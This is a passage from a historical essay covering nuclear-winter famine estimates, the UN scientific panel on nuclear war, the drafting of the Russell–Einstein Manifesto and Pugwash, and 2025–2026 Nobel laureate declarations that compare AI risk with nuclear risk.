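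Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that large studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme forecasts of cold but upheld the general finding. Work on the subject revived in 2007, when researchers found that even the reduced arsenals of the United States and Russia could cause cooling as severe as that of the last ice age.

### The famine models

The best-known estimate of deaths comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries, and then worked out how many people each country could feed. Four of their six wars were:

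| War | Warheads | Soot in the stratosphere | Deaths in the attacks | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

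These figures assume that all international trade in food stops, that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. In the model, each country feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day, and the rest starve. The model leaves out some things that would make matters worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. It also leaves out extra ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines this effect for wars with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, and finds a marked rise in the risk of sunburn, especially for people with lighter skin.

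Critics have concentrated on the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires of the 100-bomb war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the earth for long. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues replied that Reisner's group had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. In 2020 a group at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel there was. Better measurements of fuel could settle part of this dispute. The dataset *COMBUST* (2025) contains estimates of the burnable material in built-up areas of the United States, but estimates for Indian and Pakistani cities would be more useful for studying the 100-bomb war.

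Ross points out that the scientists who doubt a severe nuclear winter mostly work for the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and that such a winter would undermine the case for striking first. Scientists who want disarmament have a motive to find that the winter would be severe, but neither motive is evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review by the National Academies requested by the US Congress, did no modelling and, under its terms of reference, left out fallout. It found that the uncertainties begin with the choice of targets and accumulate at every later step, from fires and smoke to harvests and government responses. It criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of warheads, or the use of whole arsenals when about half was more likely. The largest of its four scenarios has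 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's American–Russian war. The review did not give a death toll or choose between the rival models.

Xia's largest wars also look large compared with current arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 12,200 nuclear warheads existed in January 2025, down from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The United States and Russia owned nearly 90% of the 2025 total and had about 3,500 warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. India and Pakistan together had about 350, so they could not yet fight the 500-warhead war. Even so, the smaller wars in the table would cause the worst famines in history if the soot estimates are right.

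### Mass death and extinction

Even in the worst war Xia modelled, more than a billion people would still have food. At Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026), Robock said that starvation could kill "most of humanity", which is the most severe outcome in the famine models. For humans to go extinct, something would also have to kill the survivors, including those far from the fighting. Boyd and Wilson's *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022) identified Australia, New Zealand and several smaller islands as places that might still feed their people.

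In *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (1983), the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that the extinction of mankind "cannot be excluded" after a war between the superpowers. They considered much larger arsenals and deeper cold than most later studies, but their caution is still partly justified, because no model covers everything that might go wrong for the survivors at once. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000, counting a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

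*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) collected forecasts up to 2100 from a larger group of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting world events. The typical superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of mankind within a five-year period, and a 0.074% chance that they would cause extinction. The specialists on nuclear risk gave 8% and 0.55%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that superforecasters put the chance of extinction after such a catastrophe at roughly 2%, and specialists at roughly 7%. The two groups differ widely, and nobody can check such forecasts against past cases, but neither thought extinction "quite likely" even after a catastrophic nuclear war.

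Russell's weaker claim, that a large nuclear war could end the species, has held up better. Nobody has shown it to be false, and the neutral countries he worried about might lose most of their people to hunger. But he was describing arsenals that did not yet exist. In 1954 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 150, nearly all of them fission bombs.

### The United Nations panel

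The United Nations is now preparing a report much like the one Russell wanted from his expert commission. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the resolution that set up an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. In November 2024, 144 states, including China, supported it in the committee vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024, seventy years and a day after Russell's broadcast.

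The panel has to assess the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the area around an explosion to the whole planet, over days to decades. Its remit includes climate, health, farming, the world economy and fallout, which the National Academies left out. The panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, described its three working groups in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025). The first studies the explosions, fires, radiation and climate, the second studies the direct harm to people, animals and crops, and the third studies the economic and political breakdown that might follow. Cetto's deputy is the British public-health scientist Sir Andrew Haines.

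The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists people from both sides of the dispute over nuclear winter. Georgiy Stenchikov worked on some of the first Soviet models of it in the 1980s. Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos urged the National Academies' committee in 2023 to be "very even handed" about the effects of nuclear weapons. Zhao Wuwen is from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told The Japan Times that he hoped the panel would show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", a stronger conclusion than the famine models support.

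The panel has not yet published its assessment. It met in Geneva in September 2026, and in November Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described its work as still under way. The panel is due to submit its final report to the General Assembly in 2027. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says the panel's budget is extremely tight.

Unlike Russell's commission of neutrals, the panel includes scientists from nuclear-armed countries, who serve in a personal capacity like the other members. This may make the findings harder for those countries to dismiss, especially if Dubey and Stenchikov can agree about the smoke. But the panel's remit lacks the step Russell relied on most, because the nuclear-armed states can receive its report in the General Assembly without saying whether they accept it.

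## From the broadcast to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and warnings about AI

Russell had called on neutral governments to act, but most of the people who answered him in January 1955 were private citizens and scientists. Some of the scientists already had plans of their own.

### The letters of January 1955

One correspondent, E. M. Johnston, wanted more publicity for the talk and assumed that Russell would accept help from any organisation, including the Communist Party. Russell replied that Communist help "might be especially valuable", but he wanted to be sure of non-Communist support first. Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* traces this concern for balance through everything Russell organised over the next two years.

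The physicist Max Born, who had just won a Nobel Prize, urged Russell to arrange a statement by scientists, according to *Joseph Rotblat Founding the Pugwash Movement* (Hill and Butcher, 2011). Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate and a Communist, praised the talk and asked Russell to support an international conference that would prepare such a statement. He was president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which was known for its Soviet sympathies and was already promoting a conference. Russell replied on 4 February that he preferred "a declaration by a small number of eminent men".

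Time later traced the idea of a joint statement to Joliot-Curie's "fan letter", but the idea had reached Russell by December, when he told another correspondent that a scientists' memorandum would carry no weight in Russia "unless signed only by Communists and Fellow Travellers". He soon changed his mind. On 25 January he dictated a plan of action to his wife and, according to BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of the Russell Archives, wrote to Born about the order in which to approach scientists and neutrals.

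Joseph Rotblat had worked on the American atomic bomb, and he had deduced from the fallout on the *Lucky Dragon* that the Bikini bomb had three stages. After Stalin's death in 1953, and before Russell's broadcast, he and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, began planning a meeting with Soviet scientists. According to Rotblat's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), they had an agenda by 1955 but had not yet held the meeting.

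### Einstein and the draft

On 11 February Russell wrote to Albert Einstein, whom he had known well at Princeton during the war. McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* quotes him asking whether they could get "six men of the very highest scientific repute", headed by Einstein, to make a solemn statement on the need to avoid war. Russell wanted the signatories to suggest that uncommitted governments approach both blocs, as he had proposed in the talk. He also warned that germ warfare might soon be as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb, which strengthened his case against war as a whole. Einstein replied on 16 February that he agreed with every word. He thought "politically tinged people like Joliot" could sign if people from the other side balanced them.

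Russell had not yet given up on the expert commission. He had met the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, early in February, and he told Einstein that the scientists' declaration would run parallel to whatever India did. Bone thinks Russell considered the Indian plan more promising than the declaration until India backed away late in March.

Joliot-Curie then sent Russell to Eric Burhop, a London physicist who helped lead the British section of his federation. After they met, Russell circulated a draft, dated 5 April, that no longer mentioned a neutral commission and opened with a call for a conference of scientists. The new opening is in someone else's handwriting, possibly Burhop's, on the back of a page of the typescript. Hill and Butcher report that Russell accepted the conference reluctantly, to keep Joliot-Curie's support. Rotblat, writing 46 years later, remembered the conference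 as part of Russell's own initiative, but the draft is better evidence.

Einstein signed Russell's statement on 11 April and died on 18 April. Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced the death, and he assumed that his plan had failed. At his hotel he found Einstein's letter, which McMaster University reproduces. Einstein had written, "I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement."

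After that nobody could change the substance of the text without removing Einstein's name. Joliot-Curie accepted this when he met Russell in Paris, but he went on asking for changes until the night before publication. That night a colleague of Joliot-Curie's came to London, and after midnight the colleague and Russell agreed to leave the text alone. The objections went into notes. Joliot-Curie wanted mankind to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which would exclude civil wars and revolutions. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that states give up nuclear weapons only as part of a balanced reduction of all armaments. This was close to the Western position in the disarmament talks, since the Soviet Union had the larger army.

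### Who signed and who refused

Russell had suggested 15 other signatories to Einstein, but only five of them signed: Born, Joliot-Curie, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, the British physicist Cecil Powell and the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa. Muller, Rotblat, Percy Bridgman and Linus Pauling also signed, bringing the total to eleven, including Russell and Einstein. Nine of the eleven had Nobel Prizes.

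Several of those who refused to sign objected to some of the other signatories. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he did not mind Communists from Communist countries but disliked Communists from democratic ones. Manne Siegbahn of Sweden wrote that the eastern side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. Otto Hahn, who co-discovered nuclear fission, thought that so many Communist or eastern names would harm an appeal that he and Born were preparing. Russell's "most personal disappointment" was Lord Adrian, whose warning about radioactivity he had quoted in the broadcast and who had helped to get him reappointed at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1919.

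Russell also nearly lost Born's signature. Born had complained that Joliot-Curie and Powell were known all over the West as Communists, and Russell mistook this for a refusal to sign. He left Born's name off the list of signatories he released in July and corrected the mistake in a press statement three weeks later.

Russell had limited success in finding a politically balanced group of signatories. He had approached a Soviet, a Chinese and an Indian scientist, but none of them signed. Infeld was the only signatory from a Communist country, and Joliot-Curie was the only declared party member among the Western laureates. Still, *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) describes the manifesto as the first joint declaration against nuclear and world war signed by both Communist and non-Communist scientists.

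In the broadcast, Russell had told listeners that experts' views on the danger did not depend on their politics, but they had only his word for it. The manifesto's list of signatories gave them some evidence. It also eased the duellists' problem, because a Communist and an anti-Communist who sign the same page at the same time cannot accuse each other of weakness. But the signatures do not show how many experts disagreed, and a Nobel Prize for work on crystals or high pressures does not make someone an authority on fallout. Rotblat and Muller, who had studied what radiation does to genes, were better qualified on that subject than most of the others.

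Born and Hahn deliberately chose Western-oriented scientists for their own appeal. Eighteen Nobel laureates issued it on the island of Mainau in Lake Constance, six days after Russell released his manifesto, and 52 laureates eventually signed it, including Russell. Blitz thinks the appeal had less impact than the manifesto because it lacked Einstein's name and had no Communist signatories. Of the two, Einstein's name probably mattered more to the newspapers, which could report the manifesto as the last public act of the world's most famous scientist.

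Russell released the Manifesto on 9 July 1955 at Caxton Hall in London. He had expected few journalists and booked a small room, but ended up in the largest hall in the building. He was worried about technical questions and wanted Rotblat to chair the event. Rotblat was staying in an Irish village whose only telephone was at the police station, so he learned of the request from the police.

### What Russell changed

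The first draft of the Manifesto was a typescript of the broadcast that Russell had marked up by hand. Whole paragraphs survived with "I" changed to "we", including the call to "think in a new way", the three cities whose destruction would be a minor disaster, and the question whether mankind would renounce war. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Broadcast, December 1954 | Manifesto, July 1955 |
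|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest bomb | 25,000 times the Hiroshima bomb | 2,500 times |
| Whether a war would end the human race | "quite likely" | "might possibly" |
| Giving up nuclear weapons | No protection once war breaks out | Still no ultimate solution, but welcome as "a first step" |
| Who should act | Neutral governments and their expert commission | Scientists in conference, and all governments |
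| If people cannot forget their quarrels | "nothing lies before you but universal death" | "there lies before you the risk of universal death" |

Russell cut the quotations from Adrian and the two air marshals, which were unnecessary once scientists were signing the text. He also cut the passage on what humans had achieved in 6,000 years, including its mention of the animals. He restored one sentence, the warning of death in agony that is struck out in the BBC's transcript.

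The two changes about extinction bring the Manifesto closer to the evidence, but Russell kept the fear that many hydrogen bombs would bring "universal death" and the assurance that the best authorities were "unanimous".

Russell had political reasons for adding the paragraph that welcomes an agreement on nuclear weapons. He had for years opposed the Communist campaign to ban the bomb, but he admitted to Muller that he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". Even so, the paragraph's arguments are reasonable. Any agreement between East and West would reduce tension, and if each side believed that the other had disarmed, it would have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

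The Manifesto's closing resolution asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve them. But it no longer proposed neutral countries as go-betweens, and it did not explain how any government could make the acknowledgement first without one. The proposed conference could bring scientists together across the Iron Curtain, but it could not commit their governments.

### Pugwash

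Four days after the press conference, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Russell and Rotblat first planned to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956 prevented this, so they accepted Eaton's offer. Twenty-two scientists and other experts from ten countries met from 7 to 10 July 1957, using the agenda that Rotblat and Rabinowitch had drawn up before the Manifesto. The official list in Pugwash's *Statement* (1957) has three Soviet participants, but Kraft and Sachse count four in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). The fourth may be Vladimir Pavlichenko, who appears in the group photograph but not on the list. Participants attended as individuals and, in later years, usually met in private, which let them discuss proposals that official negotiators could not.

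McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* credits Pugwash with a "crucial role" in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The evidence for such a strong claim is thin. Kraft and Sachse cite historians who found that the conferences supplied ideas and a channel between the blocs, but they call the question of influence on governments "thorny". History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb* also credits Pugwash with laying the groundwork for the treaty, but it gives more detail about public protest, which pushed President Kennedy away from atmospheric tests. Kennedy's emissary to the Soviet leader had founded an American protest group. In 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics.

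The Manifesto's influence on the last Soviet leaders is better documented, because two of them acknowledged it. Eduard Shevardnadze, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister, said it had offered politicians "the key to the most troublesome and complex riddles of the age". Georgi Arbatov, an adviser, traced major ideas in Gorbachev's "new thinking" to Einstein and Russell. An article on History News Network concludes that Gorbachev "clearly drew" that phrase from the Manifesto. The phrase resembles Russell's "think in a new way", but the article quotes no remark in which Gorbachev mentions Russell or Einstein.

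### The Chicago and Rome declarations

In July 2025, eighty years after the first atomic test, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross had started the project after laureates issued a new Mainau Declaration in 2024, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Pugwash co-hosted the meeting, which therefore grew out of Born and Hahn's appeal as well as Russell's.

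The declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) is mainly about nuclear arms. In a paragraph on AI, the participants called for human control over nuclear command and more time to judge whether a warning is reliable. Because humans make mistakes too, they wanted at least two people involved in any decision to use nuclear force. They ended by asking leaders to follow the words of Russell and Einstein: "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Their plural wording, "We appeal as human beings", shows that they were quoting the Manifesto rather than the broadcast, in which Russell made the appeal in the singular seven weeks before he wrote to Einstein about a statement.

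A year later a second assembly met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war together. Pugwash was an organising partner, and people from AI companies, including Google DeepMind, attended. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), issued on 16 July, ends with the same quotation, followed by a sentence about the survival of future generations. That sentence is identical to the last line of the Chicago declaration, which the drafters evidently had in front of them.

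The Rome participants made three main demands about AI:

- **Self-improving AI.** No organisation should start, and no government should allow, fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor the process and stop it.
- **A coordinated slowdown.** Governments, companies and international organisations should make it possible to slow the most advanced AI development together, using verification and tests by both insiders and outsiders.
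- **Nuclear launches.** An automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and a treaty should forbid the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems.

The first demand sets a condition rather than a ban, and how strict it is depends on what counts as being able to stop such a system. The third still allows AI in early warning and in advice to commanders. An officer with a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's assessment would still make the final decision, but the assessment might in effect determine it. The participants addressed part of this problem by asking nuclear states to extend decision time and to stop planning to launch on warning of an attack.

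In both declarations the laureates borrowed Russell's appeal and wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, but they did not repeat his call to renounce war. Russell had expected any ban on the weapons to fail without that step.

### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

The best-known scientists' warning about AI is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In it, hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence does not quote Russell, but its organisers, like him, relied on eminent names and a danger common to everyone. It contains no argument and no remedy,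 so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Some signatories were building the technology, whereas Russell's were outside the weapons programmes.

Other AI scientists have looked to Cold War cooperation as a model. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers declared that scientific and governmental coordination had helped to avert thermonuclear catastrophe, and that people needed to coordinate again. Small meetings of scientists from rival powers closely resemble Pugwash, though this does not establish that the organisers copied it. Pugwash itself brought together 20 specialists the day before the Rome assembly, and its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists the lessons of arms control for governing AI among their topics. At the assembly, Pugwash's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, said that humanity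 stood at "another historic crossroads".

Critics doubt that AI is like nuclear weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that limiting access to powerful AI, as governments limit access to bomb materials, would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

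These objections count most against a policy of renunciation. Hydrogen bombs weren't needed to treat disease, so the world could give them up, as Russell asked, without losing much. The Rome participants wanted AI for medicine and science, so they could ask only for restraint. The evidence also differs. By 1954 the Bikini test had shown how a bomb could kill people a hundred miles away, and people disputed how far the effect would extend. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction depends on what future systems can do and whether people can control them, and no single test has settled either question.

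The comparison works better for the rivalry between developers. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, and one that proposes a joint slowdown may, like Russell's duellists, look as if it is already losing. His objection to paper bans also applies, because a developer could promise to stop and carry on in secret. The Rome participants called for verification to address this, but did not say who would inspect the developers or what would happen to one that cheated.
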